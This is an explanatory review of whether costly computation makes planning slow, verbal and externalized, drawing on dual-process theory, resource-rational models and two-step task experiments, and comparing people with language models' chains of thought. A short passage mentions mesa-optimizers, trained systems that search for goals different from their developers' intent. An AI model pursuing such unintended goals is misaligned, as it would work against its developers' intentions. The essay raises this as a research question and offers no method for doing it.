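# Does the cost of thinking push planning into slow, externalized reasoning? People and language models compared

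## What are fast thinking, slow thinking and externalized planning?

Planning means choosing an action by working out what sequences of actions would lead to. People plan when they play chess, pack for a trip or decide what to finish before lunch. Much of what they do in a day takes no planning, because they have done it before and can repeat it. Psychologists often describe this as the difference between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Slow thinking often happens in words, or with the help of paper and objects. One explanation for this pattern is that working things out takes time and effort, so people should save it for choices where the benefit is large enough. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, seem to behave similarly. They can answer easy questions immediately, and they write out their working on hard ones.

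A drive home illustrates the main ideas. On most evenings the driver turns left at the church out of habit. This is a cached response, an action chosen from stored experience without working out its consequences again. On Thursday she also has to collect medicine from the vet, pick up a parcel and buy frozen food, so she can't rely on habit to choose the route. She can picture the streets one leg at a time without using words, which is silent step-by-step planning. She can talk herself through the route in her head ("vet first, they shut at six"), which psychologists call inner speech. Or she can write the three stops and their closing times on an envelope and cross out the orders that don't work. This is externalized planning, because the intermediate steps are outside her head. She may well end up with the same route whichever method she uses.

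*Cognitive Processes in Planning* (Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth, 1978) studied a bigger version of the Thursday problem. The planner has just left a health club at 11:00, must fetch a car from a garage by 5:30, would like to see a film at 1:00, 3:00 or 5:00, and has ten other errands, which is more than the day allows. Five people thought aloud while working on six versions of the task, producing thirty records. On Hayes-Roth and Hayes-Roth's account, people plan opportunistically, working on whichever part of the plan looks most ready and moving between the general approach and a particular stop, and between the end of the day and its beginning. So planning "step by step" need not mean working from the first step to the last. The records can't show whether these people would have used words if left alone, because the experimenters had them talk to collect the data.

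Problems like this one grow quickly. Three errands can go in 6 different orders, and ten can go in 3,628,800. Routes can involve even more possibilities. Pablo Fernandez Velasco, who worked on a study of London taxi drivers, explained in an article from the Champalimaud Foundation (2025) that for a trip of 30 streets, even a minimal tree search, which follows each branch of the possibilities in turn, would have to evaluate more than a billion sequences of streets. (Two ways onward at each of 30 steps gives 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion.) The drivers in *Expert navigators deploy rational complexity-based decision precaching for large-scale real-world planning* (Fernandez Velasco, Griesbauer, Brunec and colleagues, 2025) know a network of over 26,000 streets and still produce routes across it, so they must be using a method that takes much less computation than checking every possibility.

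### Fast and slow processes

The standard account of the two sorts of thinking is dual-process theory. It has many versions, and its supporters long described the two sorts with lists of paired adjectives, such as fast and slow, unconscious and conscious, associative and rule-based, and biased and correct. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) shorten the list by separating the features that define each sort of process from those that only tend to accompany it.

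A fast process, which they call Type 1 and others call System 1, is autonomous, meaning that it runs when something triggers it. It uses little working memory, the small mental store that holds information while a person uses it. Fast processes include some emotional responses, conditioning, any innate specialized mechanisms people have, and skills practiced until they became automatic, such as the left turn at the church.

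A slow process (Type 2, System 2) needs working memory. It also involves what Stanovich calls cognitive decoupling, the ability to keep a supposition separate from what one believes. For example, the driver imagines that she has already been to the vet while knowing that she is still in the office car park. She could not compare routes without that ability, so planning in the full sense is slow thinking by definition.

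The other features on the old lists, including slowness and working in series, are correlates. Evans and Stanovich generally expect the slow process to be slow and sequential because it relies on a store of limited capacity. But they consider it a fallacy to infer from a quick answer that a fast process produced it, or to blame all errors on fast processes and credit all correct answers to slow ones. Nor does a slow answer show that a slow process produced it, since a driver may hesitate because she is tired or because two habits conflict. Their list does not include words or paper.

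Their best evidence that the division matters comes from experiments on belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion sounds true. One example is the argument that no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true but does not follow. In experiments that Evans, Barston and Pollard published in 1983, participants accepted it as valid in 71 percent of responses. They accepted an argument of the same form, with the conclusion that some millionaires are not rich people, in only 10 percent. When later experimenters hurried participants or made them hold something else in memory, their logic got worse and their belief bias got stronger. A harder task alone would be expected to produce more guessing, but here it was as though the extra demand had removed the influence of logic and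 left the influence of belief.

Evans and Stanovich use results like these to propose that the fast process supplies a default and the slow one sometimes intervenes. Working memory is too scarce to use on everything, so the slow process intervenes only when difficulty, novelty and motivation combine to require it. Their argument already rests on limited mental resources, although they put no numbers on them.

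### Does thinking really come in two kinds?

In a short letter, *The Insidious Number Two*, the psychologists David Melnikoff and John Bargh restate their case for abandoning the whole typology (Melnikoff and Bargh, 2018). Writers commonly bundle four features together: whether a process is conscious, efficient, intentional and controllable. Melnikoff and Bargh argue that nobody has shown that these features correlate, that there are good reasons to think they don't, and that the features themselves are incoherent.

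One of their examples is a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people first think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* relates that the first answer is intentional, because no answer comes to mind unless a person is trying to solve the puzzle, and uncontrollable, because no experimental manipulation has made people come up with a different first answer. A response that is both intentional and uncontrollable fits neither column of the usual table of fast and slow thinking.

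Pennycook, De Neys, Evans, Stanovich and Thompson replied that Melnikoff and Bargh were attacking an outdated theory. They wrote that dual-process theory needs only one feature that divides thinking in two, and that other features need not correlate with it. Melnikoff and Bargh answered that a defining feature that correlates with nothing predicts nothing. They also quoted passages in which Pennycook and colleagues still list "fast", "autonomous" and "unconscious" together. Their point about the quoted passages is fair, but their argument about prediction is less convincing, because reliance on working memory does yield predictions. Experimenters used it to predict that a memory load would impair logical reasoning, and found that it did. The critics have shown that the presence of one feature is not enough to infer the others.

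Wim De Neys, a co-author of that reply, later raised a different difficulty in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (2023). He disputes the assumption that fast processes cannot produce certain answers. Much of his evidence comes from experiments in which people answer the same problem twice. The first time, they must give whatever comes to mind, usually against a deadline, while remembering something unrelated, or both. The second time, they can take as long as they like. People who finish with 5 cents typically don't begin with 10 and correct themselves, as they should if logical answers required slow thinking. They were often right the first time, which also makes it hard to maintain that 10 cents is the first answer to occur to everyone. De Neys also cites a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll, in which restricting deliberation across a wide range of such problems lowered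 accuracy only from 62 to 52 percent.

These findings have limits, some of which De Neys points out himself. A deadline can't guarantee that a person did no deliberate thinking. People who give the right answer at once often struggle to justify it, and they may be responding to surface features that usually go with valid arguments. De Neys uses multiplication to illustrate how people can reach the same answer by different means. An adult sees 3 × 10 and thinks "30", while a child of eight adds 10 and 10 and 10. The adult may use the addition if asked for a reason. Practice presumably turned the slow method into the fast one, though De Neys acknowledges that direct evidence for this is still limited.

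Unlike planning Thursday's three errands, laboratory puzzles of this sort are also short and draw on arithmetic and logic that educated adults have met many times. De Neys grants that when a problem is new and no intuition suggests an answer, a person can only deliberate. His findings still matter for planning in one respect, since a sensible route does not prove that anybody planned it. A courier who has done the same round for ten years may know the route without having to work it out.

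De Neys also proposes that fast processes produce several candidate answers of different strengths, and that people start thinking hard when the strongest candidates are similar in strength. A common alternative explanation is that people start when their slow answer conflicts with their fast one, but this requires them to have worked out the slow answer already, so they save no effort. In formal models of when to think, the decision depends on whether the expected gain from thinking justifies the time and effort.

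This leaves open whether fast and slow thinking differ in kind or only in degree, though many psychologists now favor degree. *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* describes the suggestion that they differ only in how automatic a process is and how much it involves working memory. A recent experiment supports this view. In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, Forst and Glöckner (2026) had 128 people make 60 choices between two stocks, using forecasts from four experts with known track records. They told one group to decide quickly and spontaneously, and the other to take their time and reflect. The reflective group took longer and came closer to the statistically correct choices, but showed no sign of switching to rule-based, step-by-step strategies. The same model fitted most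 people best in both groups. It is a network in which pieces of evidence support or suppress one another in parallel until the network settles on one option.

That is decent evidence for a continuum in how people weigh evidence. It is weaker evidence about planning, because participants saw all the information on the screen at once and didn't have to imagine a sequence of actions. Evans and Stanovich accept that people vary continuously in how carefully they use slow thinking, but deny that this removes the difference in kind between fast and slow thinking.

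The dispute matters little for the question of cost. Cost can explain when people plan only if some thinking costs more than other thinking, and the costlier thinking leads to better choices at least sometimes. A continuum of costly planning meets both conditions without two separate systems. "Fast process" and "slow process" can then name the two ends of a range, with the driver's habitual turn near the fast end and her envelope near the slow end.

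### Slow, verbal and external are separate properties

Planning on the back of an envelope is slow and serial, uses words, and puts intermediate steps outside the head. These three properties often occur together, so people can easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of another. A long pause before a chess move suggests slow thinking, but the player may not have been thinking in words. If someone plans worse without a pencil, that shows they rely on an external aid, but they may have used the pencil to sketch rather than write. The table gives an example of each combination, including some that don't involve planning.

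| Slow and serial? | Verbal? | External? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Writing three stops on an envelope and crossing out the orders that fail |
| Yes | Yes | No | Telling oneself silently "vet first, they shut at six" |
| Yes | No | Yes | Sliding a coin around a street map to try out routes |
| Yes | No | No | Picturing the streets one leg at a time |
| No | Yes | No | The word "thirty" coming to mind at the sight of 3 × 10 |
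| No | No | Yes | Turning a jigsaw piece in the fingers until it looks right |
| No | No | No | Turning left at the church out of habit |

The remaining combination, fast, verbal and external, has no row. A person who blurts out "thirty" says an answer aloud but no intermediate steps, because there were none. A person fitting a jigsaw piece does take intermediate steps externally, moving the piece by hand from one position to the next and looking at each.

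### What thinking costs

Thinking can be costly in several ways, which do not always increase together. It takes time, so a person who spends ten minutes planning with the envelope may find that the vet has shut, even if the finished route is perfect. A closely related cost is the loss of whatever else the person could have been doing, which economists call opportunity cost. For an hour of planning, this is higher on the morning of an exam than in a waiting room. De Neys notes that a laboratory participant has only one task to attend to, while people outside the laboratory always have several, so a more pressing task may be reason enough to stop thinking about the first.

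Planning also uses energy. Brains use energy all the time, so the relevant figure is the extra amount that a bout of planning uses, not the energy needed to run a brain that can plan.

Thinking also occupies working memory, though it doesn't use it up. While the driver holds two candidate routes in mind, she has less room for anything else, and if she tries to hold five she will probably lose one. Tasks therefore often interfere with each other. Planning the route while merging onto a motorway may spoil the plan or the merge, even when there is plenty of time for both. Toplak and colleagues, in a 2014 paper that Melnikoff and Bargh quote, say that slow thinking takes up attention, takes longer, interferes with other thoughts and actions, and demands concentration that people often find unpleasant.

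Whether it helps to write a plan on the envelope depends on whether time or working memory is scarce. Writing takes longer than thinking silently, at least for a short list, so if only time mattered, people would often do better to plan in their heads. Paper is more useful if the problem is limited working memory, because the envelope will hold the closing times for as long as anybody needs them. The general claim that "planning is costly" therefore does not predict that people will plan in words or on paper unless it also specifies what is scarce.

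### Language models, and how the question arose in AI

A language model is a program that continues text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts them into lists of numbers. These pass through a fixed stack of layers, each of which transforms the previous layer's output, to produce probabilities for the next token. One run through the stack is called a forward pass and produces one token. The program adds that token to the text and runs the stack again. Because the number of layers is fixed, a single pass can perform only a limited number of operations in sequence. A model can perform more by writing intermediate steps before its answer and using them as input as it continues. This text is called its chain of thought. A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by rewarding correct answers, to write a long chain of thought before it replies.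 Like the words on the envelope, this chain of thought is serial, verbal and external.

The question of how the effort of thinking affects planning arose in AI safety from concern about mesa-optimizers. These are trained systems that themselves search for actions that serve a goal, which may differ from the one their developers intended. Some people hoped that penalizing computation during training would favor stored responses over search, and so keep trained systems from becoming planners. Humans seem to have kept planning under similar pressure, since thinking has always taken them time and energy.

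## Why would costly computation make planning slow and serial?

The value of computation is the expected improvement in decision quality from more thinking, minus the resources it uses. More thinking is worthwhile when this value is positive.

Suppose someone has two options, and the better one is worth 10 points more than the other. They pick the better option 70 percent of the time by intuition and 95 percent of the time by planning, so planning gains them 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 points on average. Suppose planning also takes five seconds. If each second is worth 0.3 points, planning uses 1.5 points' worth of time, for a net gain of one point. If each second is worth 0.6 points, planning uses 3 points' worth of time, and the person does better to trust intuition. The two methods are equally good when each second is worth 0.5 points.

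Practice can change whether planning is worth the time, even when the value of time stays the same. Once intuition finds the better option 90 percent of the time, the same five seconds of planning gain only half a point, less than the 1.5 points that the time is worth at 0.3 points a second. A newcomer to a city may therefore be right to plan a drive that a resident is right to do from habit.

Lieder and Griffiths (2020) build a general method on this idea in *Resource-rational analysis*. Under the classic theory of rational choice, people should pick the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its outcomes weighted by their probability. Resource-rational analysis also accounts for the work of finding that action, which the classic theory leaves out. A researcher specifies the problem people face and the limits on their time and mental resources, derives the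 best way of thinking within those limits, and compares it with what people do. This standard for the best way of thinking comes from AI, where a program is bounded-optimal for a machine if no other program the machine could run would do better. Some program always meets this standard, but often no real machine can maximize expected utility exactly.

The method takes the mind's computational architecture as given. It can explain how a mind with one slow planner should use that planner, but it needs a further premise to explain why the mind has only one.

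### Why have a fast process and a slow one?

Working out the value of computation also takes computation. To know exactly what five more seconds of thought would gain, a person would have to know what they would discover in that time. Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2017), in *When Does Bounded-Optimal Metareasoning Favor Few Cognitive Systems?*, suggest that people may get around this by choosing from a small set of ready-made systems that each do a different amount of computation. Milli, Lieder and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational reinterpretation of dual-process theories*, then ask why the set would contain two systems, as dual-process theory supposes, rather than one or dozens.

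Their model optimizes the whole set of systems. For each decision in a given range, the mind picks a system, runs it and acts on the result. The set's score is the quality of the decisions minus a penalty for the effort of running the systems and choosing among them. A larger set lets the mind match its effort more closely to each decision. But each additional system is another candidate to consider, so choosing takes longer, even when the decision is trivial.

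Here is an invented example of how this can favor two systems. Suppose the worse option is worth nothing, the better one is worth 1, 10 or 40 points equally often, and each second used takes 0.3 points off the score. The table gives the average score of three possible systems after this deduction.

| Value of the better option | Fast (instant, 70% right) | Medium (2 seconds, 88% right) | Slow (5 seconds, 95% right) |
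|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.70 | 0.28 | −0.55 |
| 10 points | 7.0 | 8.2 | 8.0 |
| 40 points | 28.0 | 34.6 | 36.5 |

A mind with only the slow system averages 14.65 points a decision. Adding the fast system raises this to 15.07, because the mind stops wasting five seconds on trivial choices. Adding the medium system as well raises it only to 15.13. If having to choose among systems subtracts 0.2 points for each system after the first, the averages become 14.65, 14.87 and 14.73, so the fast and slow pair does best. If it subtracts 0.5 points, the slow system alone does best, and if it subtracts 0.02, all three together do best. If every decision were worth 10 points, the medium system alone would beat any combination.

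In the simulations, the best number of systems also depended on how variable the environment was and how hard it was to decide which system to use. When two systems were best, one was fast and error-prone and the other was slow and accurate. The 2017 version found this both for a single choice between two alternatives and for planning when actions lead to new situations with certain probabilities. So the demands of computation can produce the division that dual-process theory describes, but only in some environments. Where choosing between systems is easy and decisions vary a lot, the same reasoning favors many systems, which would look more like the continuum that many psychologists now prefer.

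The choice of system could itself be a habit, in which case it would not require another system to make it. For example, a driver might have learned to reach for an envelope whenever she has more than two stops.

### When should planning take over from habit?

Two influential models give specific rules for choosing between a cached response and a plan. Both are meant to explain experiments in which rats learn to press a lever and then collect a food pellet from a tray. The experimenters then make the pellets unattractive, by letting the rats eat their fill or by pairing the pellets with illness, and test whether the rats still press. They deliver no pellets during this test, so the rats can't learn anything about the food from pressing. Rats with moderate training press much less, while those with extensive training keep pressing.

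Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, explain the difference by two ways of estimating an action's value. Caching stores one number for each action in each situation, summarizing how much reward has tended to follow. The number is easy to look up, but it doesn't record what the reward was, so it stays the same when the pellets lose their appeal. Tree search recalculates the value by chaining predictions (press the lever, a pellet drops, go to the tray, eat), so it reflects the change immediately. In their model, the less uncertain estimate controls behavior.

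Early in training, that is usually tree search, because it makes better use of limited experience. A new fact about the food immediately affects the value of every action that leads to it. Caching learns each value partly from the value stored for the next situation, so a reward affects the values of earlier actions only after repeated experience. Cached values become more reliable with practice. Practice does not remove all the error from tree search, because in a large tree the brain has to take shortcuts such as ignoring some branches. The model represents this error as noise that builds up with each step of search.

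In the simulations, caching eventually took over control of pressing the lever, while tree search kept control of going to the tray, which is one step closer to the food. Experiments on rats show the same pattern, though Daw and colleagues call that evidence less persuasive. They also explain why rats with two actions and two kinds of food remain sensitive to the change even after long training. These rats' experience is spread over more situations, so their cached values are less certain.

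This rule includes no penalty for time. A long search loses control of the rat's behavior because its answer is unreliable, and this would happen even if the rat had unlimited time.

Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, do charge for time. In their model an animal deliberates about an action when

value of perfect information > average reward rate × deliberation time.

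The left side is the expected benefit of learning exactly what the action is worth. The right side is what the animal could have earned in the time it spent thinking. Suppose an animal's habitual estimates are 10 points for the left arm of a maze and 8 for the right. The 8 is certain, but the 10 is an average of two equally likely values, 5 and 15. Finding out the true value changes nothing if it is 15, but if it is 5, the animal can switch arms and gain 3 points. The information is worth half of 3, or 1.5 points. Deliberating for five seconds is therefore worthwhile where the animal earns 0.2 points a second, but not where it earns 0.4.

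Suppose that more training narrows the possible values of the left arm to 9 and 11. Nothing the animal could find out would then change its choice, so it should stop deliberating. This fits an old observation that rats pause at the junction of a T-shaped maze and look from one arm to the other, but do so less after long practice. The rule also predicts that an animal will keep deliberating between two actions of equal value, since even a little new information about either could change its choice.

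Keramati and colleagues have a good answer to the worry that deciding whether to think itself takes computation. The animal can quickly calculate the value of information from its cached estimates, without starting to plan. But this means the rule can't take account of news that hasn't changed those estimates. If a driver hears on the radio that the road by the church has closed, her cached value for turning left remains high and certain, so under the rule she would still turn left without planning. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge that spoken instructions create this problem. They also assume that planning yields perfect information, which overstates the benefit of planning.

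### Scarce machinery and scarce time

Keramati and colleagues assume that planning is slow, and Milli and colleagues' model includes a slow system as one option. Explaining why planning is slow requires considering how much machinery is available to do it.

A decision with three options at each of four steps has 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 end points. A simulator here means anything that can work out the result of one move at a time. With 81 simulators, each can follow its own route, and the search finishes in four steps. A single simulator has to explore the 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 branches in turn, which takes 120 steps. This assumes that it remembers each junction and can return there. If it had to start again for every route, it would need 81 × 4 = 324 steps. One simulator can therefore do the work of many if it has enough time and somewhere to record its position in the search.

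The best arrangement depends on what is heavily penalized. Suppose searching the tree leads to a choice worth 10 points more than the cached response. The table shows the total penalty for the search under three sets of penalty rates.

| Simulators | Steps needed | Machinery scarce (3 per simulator, 0.03 per step) | Time scarce (0.1 per simulator, 0.3 per step) | Both scarce (3 per simulator, 0.3 per step) |
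|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 6.6 | 36.1 | 39.0 |
| 3 | 40 | 10.2 | 12.3 | 21.0 |
| 9 | 14 | 27.4 | 5.1 | 31.2 |
| 27 | 6 | 81.2 | 4.5 | 82.8 |
| 81 | 4 | 243.1 | 9.3 | 244.2 |

The best choice is one simulator working slowly through the tree when simulators carry a high penalty and time a low one, and 27 simulators working in parallel when the penalties are reversed. When both penalties are high, every search loses at least the 10 points it would gain, so the cached response is best. Higher penalties on computation therefore don't always favor slow, serial planning. A high penalty on time pushes a planner that can't add simulators toward cached responses instead.

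A planner can also reduce computation by searching fewer branches. Dropping the least promising option at every junction leaves 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 branches, but it risks dropping the best route. The reduction is so large that we shouldn't expect people to search whole trees, even small ones.

Stored responses also take up machinery. The tree has 40 junctions, so a complete set of habits needs 40 stored actions. With ten possible goals, it needs 400, while a planner can use the same simulator for all ten. This complicates the hope in AI safety that penalizing computation would keep trained systems from becoming planners. A penalty on the time per decision favors stored responses, but a penalty on the size of the system could favor a small planner that the system reuses.

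### Is energy the scarce resource?

Goal-directed thinking uses little extra energy, although energy is an obvious candidate for what makes computation costly. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) reports that such thinking raises the brain's glucose consumption by only about 5 percent, and that making a task harder changes little once the person has started it. The human brain makes up 2 percent of the body's weight and accounts for 20 percent of its resting metabolism, but most of that energy goes to maintenance and to activity unrelated to the task at hand.

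Their figure for the whole brain is about 17 watts, so 5 percent is 0.85 watts. At that rate, an hour of hard planning would use about 0.7 kilocalories, the energy in less than a fifth of a gram of sugar. People are unlikely to put off planning a trip to save so little energy. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, have failed to support an older theory that mental effort uses up a limited supply of fuel.

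The 5 percent is an average over the whole brain, and it is partly held down because regions that a task doesn't need become relatively less active while others become more active. Local energy use could therefore be higher than the average implies. Philipp Haueis, who wrote a paper on the subject with David Colaço, takes the opposing view in AlphaGalileo's *Thinking Takes Energy*, arguing that the energy used in thinking helps to explain why attention is limited.

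The two positions are easier to reconcile if energy limits how much machinery a brain has. Running a simulator for another minute may take little energy, while growing a second one and keeping it alive for a lifetime may take a lot. Jamadar and colleagues report that sending signals over long distances in the brain takes up to 35 times as much energy as computing in local circuits, and that signaling uses up to 67 percent more energy in the regions that expanded most in human evolution, which support complex thought, than in older sensory and motor regions. Energy limits may thus have helped make planning machinery scarce over evolutionary time, but they are a weak explanation of why a person stops thinking after five minutes.

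### Opportunity cost and interference

Opportunity cost is a better explanation of why people stop. Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed in 2013 that the unpleasant feeling of mental effort signals the value of the best alternative use of the same mental resources. On this account, a student finds revision tiring partly because she could be using the phone on her desk instead.

Opportunity cost theory has trouble explaining how people respond to a simple memory task. In the N-back task, people watch a series of letters and say whether each one matches the letter one, two or more places earlier. Otto, Westbrook and Daunizeau (2026) report in their review, *Why is cognitive effort experienced as costly?*, that people rate the task as more effortful the further back they must remember. Some will give up money or accept physical pain to avoid the hardest versions. Yet whatever else they could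 be doing, such as daydreaming, is presumably worth the same whether they are looking two letters back or three. Opportunity cost can explain the difference if the easier version leaves some capacity free for daydreaming and the harder one takes it away. Otto and colleagues point out that the theory then depends heavily on how one defines opportunity cost, and may be under-constrained.

Opportunity cost also presupposes that the mind can't do both things at once. In 2021, Sebastian Musslick and Jonathan Cohen offered a reason why it can't. Brains learn faster and apply what they learn more widely when different tasks share representations, the patterns of activity that stand for things in the world. But two tasks that use the same representation at the same time can corrupt each other, and even a small overlap can do serious damage, so the safest policy is to do them one after the other.

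This would explain why a brain with billions of neurons working in parallel might still have something close to a single simulator for planning. A driver comparing two routes presumably uses the same knowledge of the streets and the same sense of where she is for both. If she imagined being at the vet and at the parcel depot at the same time, she might mix up which streets lead where. More neurons would help only if they came with a separate map, which she would have to learn and update separately.

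Otto and colleagues list findings that fit the interference account. People prefer to avoid switching between tasks that use the same stimuli and responses under different rules. Ignoring distracting letters is one of the most demanding parts of the N-back task, judging by the wages people ask for doing it. And people can learn to do two things at once, but only after extreme practice, and mostly when the tasks use different senses and different kinds of response. None of these findings tests planning directly. Still, interference explains why deliberate thought is serial better than the rival accounts do, since the opportunity cost account assumes the bottleneck and the energy account explains at most why machinery is scarce.

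### How good is the evidence for a serial bottleneck?

The classic evidence comes from dual-task experiments, in which a person hears a tone and says whether it is high or low, and a moment later sees a letter and presses the matching key. The shorter the gap between the tone and the letter, the longer the person takes to press the key after the letter appears. Harold Pashler and other psychologists explain this delay by supposing that people can perceive two things at once but can choose only one response at a time. Suppose a person finishes choosing the first response 300 milliseconds after the tone and takes 100 milliseconds to recognize a letter. If the letter appears 200 milliseconds after the tone, the person recognizes it at 300 and can choose the key without delay. If it appears at 50, the person recognizes it at 150 but can't start choosing the key for another 150 milliseconds. For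 gaps under 200 milliseconds, each millisecond taken off the gap adds a millisecond to the delay.

The effect is robust and appears even when both tasks are very easy. But it concerns choosing a response, which takes a fraction of a second, and planning a route involves much more. Practice can also shrink the delay considerably, which fits the interference account better than the idea of fixed hardware that handles one item at a time.

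Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister measured how much information people's behavior conveys. A fast typist hits about ten keys a second. Because English is predictable, each letter carries only about one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. That makes about 10 bits a second, and they found similar rates across very different activities. They estimate that the senses take in about a billion bits a second.

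The contrast supports serial planning only indirectly. The 10 bits measure output, which would be slow even if the brain examined hundreds of plans in parallel and then acted on one, because a person has only one body. The estimate does rule out the idea that people are slow because too little information reaches them.

### Could a theory of costly thinking explain anything?

The most common complaint about resource-rational models is that a researcher can make almost any behavior look optimal by choosing the right cost. In the example that opened this section, planning is worthwhile at a cost of 0.3 points a second. If someone trusts intuition anyway, the researcher can add 1.2 points for the unpleasantness of effort, which raises the cost of planning to 2.7 and makes that choice look optimal. If someone else plans at 0.6 points a second, the researcher can say that this person enjoys planning.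 Researchers have many costs to choose from, and *A timeline of cognitive costs in decision-making* (2025) draws on economics, psychology, computer science and marketing to sort them by when in a decision they arise.

Lieder and Griffiths criticize earlier work for appealing to "bounded rationality" without saying exactly what the bounds are, which leaves infinitely many explanations open. They instead take the limits from psychologists' measurements of the mind's basic operations, then hold those limits fixed while deriving the best strategy, so that a researcher cannot adjust the cost to suit the result.

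That answer works well for limits that can be measured independently, such as how long an operation takes or how much working memory holds. It works less well for the unpleasantness of effort, which researchers mostly infer from people's ratings and choices. They could measure it in one task and use it to predict behavior in another, but Otto and colleagues report that ratings and choices both shift with context, so the measurement may not hold in the second task.

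Some behavior is also hard to explain however much effort we assume thinking takes. People sometimes hold a belief that is central to their identity more firmly after seeing evidence against it. A wish to save effort could explain why they change their minds too little, but probably not why they become more convinced. For planning, experimenters can avoid much of the difficulty by charging people a known amount for each step they look ahead and predicting beforehand how far they will look.

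## Do people plan less when planning costs more?

To answer this, experimenters have to distinguish planned choices from cached responses, which usually look the same. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) introduced the two-step task, a game in which planning and repetition lead to different choices. Much of the evidence on when people plan comes from this task or later versions of it.

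### How the two-step task works

A player chooses between two symbols, A and B. A leads to a green screen 70 percent of the time and to a blue screen the other 30 percent, and B does the reverse. On the second screen, the player chooses between two more options, each with some chance of paying money. These chances drift slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

The informative turns are those on which a symbol leads to its less common screen. Suppose the player picks A, lands on blue and wins. Someone who repeats winning choices will pick A again. A planner will notice that the win makes blue more attractive and that B is more likely to lead there. If the player thought each screen gave a 50 percent chance of winning, and the win raises the estimate for blue to 60 percent, A now has a 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 60 = 53 percent chance of winning and B has a 57 percent chance.

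| What happened on the last turn | Repeater's next choice | Planner's next choice |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | Same symbol | Same symbol |
| Usual screen, no win | Other symbol | Other symbol |
| Unusual screen, win | Same symbol | Other symbol |
| Unusual screen, no win | Other symbol | Same symbol |

These are tendencies, because a single result changes a player's estimates only slightly. Researchers call the planner's strategy "model-based" because it uses a model of how the game works, and they call the repeater's strategy "model-free".

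Seventeen people played 201 turns each, with two seconds for each choice. As a group, they showed both patterns. Daw and colleagues fitted a formula that mixes the value a planner would give each symbol with the value a repeater would give it. The median player's mix was 39 percent planning and 61 percent repetition. Only 10 of the 17 individually showed the planner's pattern.

The choices alone don't show when the planning took place. A player could raise the stored value of B as soon as the win arrives, leaving nothing to work out on the next turn. Brain scans of 20 people playing a related game suggest that some of the planning happens at the moment of choice. The game used pictures of faces, tools, body parts and scenes, which activate different parts of the brain. Choices that looked planned were associated with activity in the regions that respond to the pictures further along the path.

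### Load, time pressure and stakes

Researchers can make planning harder by giving people something else to remember. In *The Curse of Planning*, Otto, Gershman and colleagues (2013) had people play the two-step task and, on some turns, do a second task at the same time. On those turns, players first saw two numbers that differed in value and in printed size. They had to remember both until the turn ended, then say which side had shown the larger value or the larger print. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018) report in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* that players relied strongly on repetition on these turns and showed almost no sign of planning.

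In 2016, Keramati and three colleagues reported that people playing a longer game also planned less when they had less time. Many planned a few steps ahead and used cached values for later steps.

Neither result shows that people weigh whether planning is worthwhile. Someone who is busy or hurried may be unable to plan, however much they would gain from it. A better test is to change the benefit of planning without changing its difficulty, but the original two-step task is poorly suited to this. In *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016) simulated players ranging from pure repeaters to pure planners and found that the planners earned no more. The two screens usually offer similar chances of reward, so the first choice matters little, and a single win or loss is weak evidence of an option's chance of reward.

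They therefore designed a version in which planning increases earnings. Each turn starts on one of two screens, and each screen offers two spaceships, one to each of the same two planets. The reward on each planet drifts over the game. A planner who finds that one planet pays well can choose the spaceship that goes there from either screen, while a repeater has learned only that one particular spaceship was a good choice. The correlation between planning and earnings was 0.55 among 184 people who played the new version and 0.10 among 197 who played the original.

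Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2017), in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems*, then multiplied the payoffs by five on randomly selected turns and told players at the start of each turn whether the stakes were high. In the new version, which 98 people played, the median weight on planning rose from 0.65 at low stakes to 0.87 at high stakes. In the original version, which 100 people played, the weight did not reliably change. Those players had noticed the stakes, because they chose their preferred option more consistently when more money was involved. So higher stakes led people to plan more only in the version where planning increased their earnings.

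The effect is modest, about a third of a standard deviation, but it helps us choose between theories. Under the 2005 rule that gives control to the less uncertain estimate, higher stakes should not change how much people plan, because multiplying a reward by five makes neither estimate more certain. As Kool and colleagues argue, a theory needs to include a comparison of the benefits of planning with the effort it takes.

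The same researchers also varied how far ahead people had to plan. In *Planning Complexity Registers as a Cost in Metacontrol*, Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2018) had 98 people play a game in which some turns began one stage earlier, so players had to look an extra step ahead to reach the same planets. The average weight on planning was 0.70 at the start of short turns and 0.50 at the start of long ones. It rose back to 0.71 on long turns after players had made their first choice and the planets were only one step away.

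Kool and colleagues ran a second experiment to check whether players planned less on long turns because they could not remember the routes. They gave 102 people ten seconds for each choice instead of two, and trained them until they could reach whichever planet they were asked for 15 times in a row. Planning increased on both short and long turns, but it was still lower on long turns, at 0.69 against 0.82. On twelve special turns, one planet held a diamond worth 200 points, while planets otherwise gave at most 9. Some players chose correctly on all twelve, so they could evidently work out the routes, but they still planned less at the start of ordinary long turns.

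That is good evidence that people were unwilling to plan and not just unable to, though a perfect score is less conclusive than it sounds because only six of the special turns were long. A player who gets each long turn right 90 percent of the time has a 53 percent chance of getting all six right. Players in both experiments also earned less on the long turns, so if they were saving effort, they gave up some money to do it.

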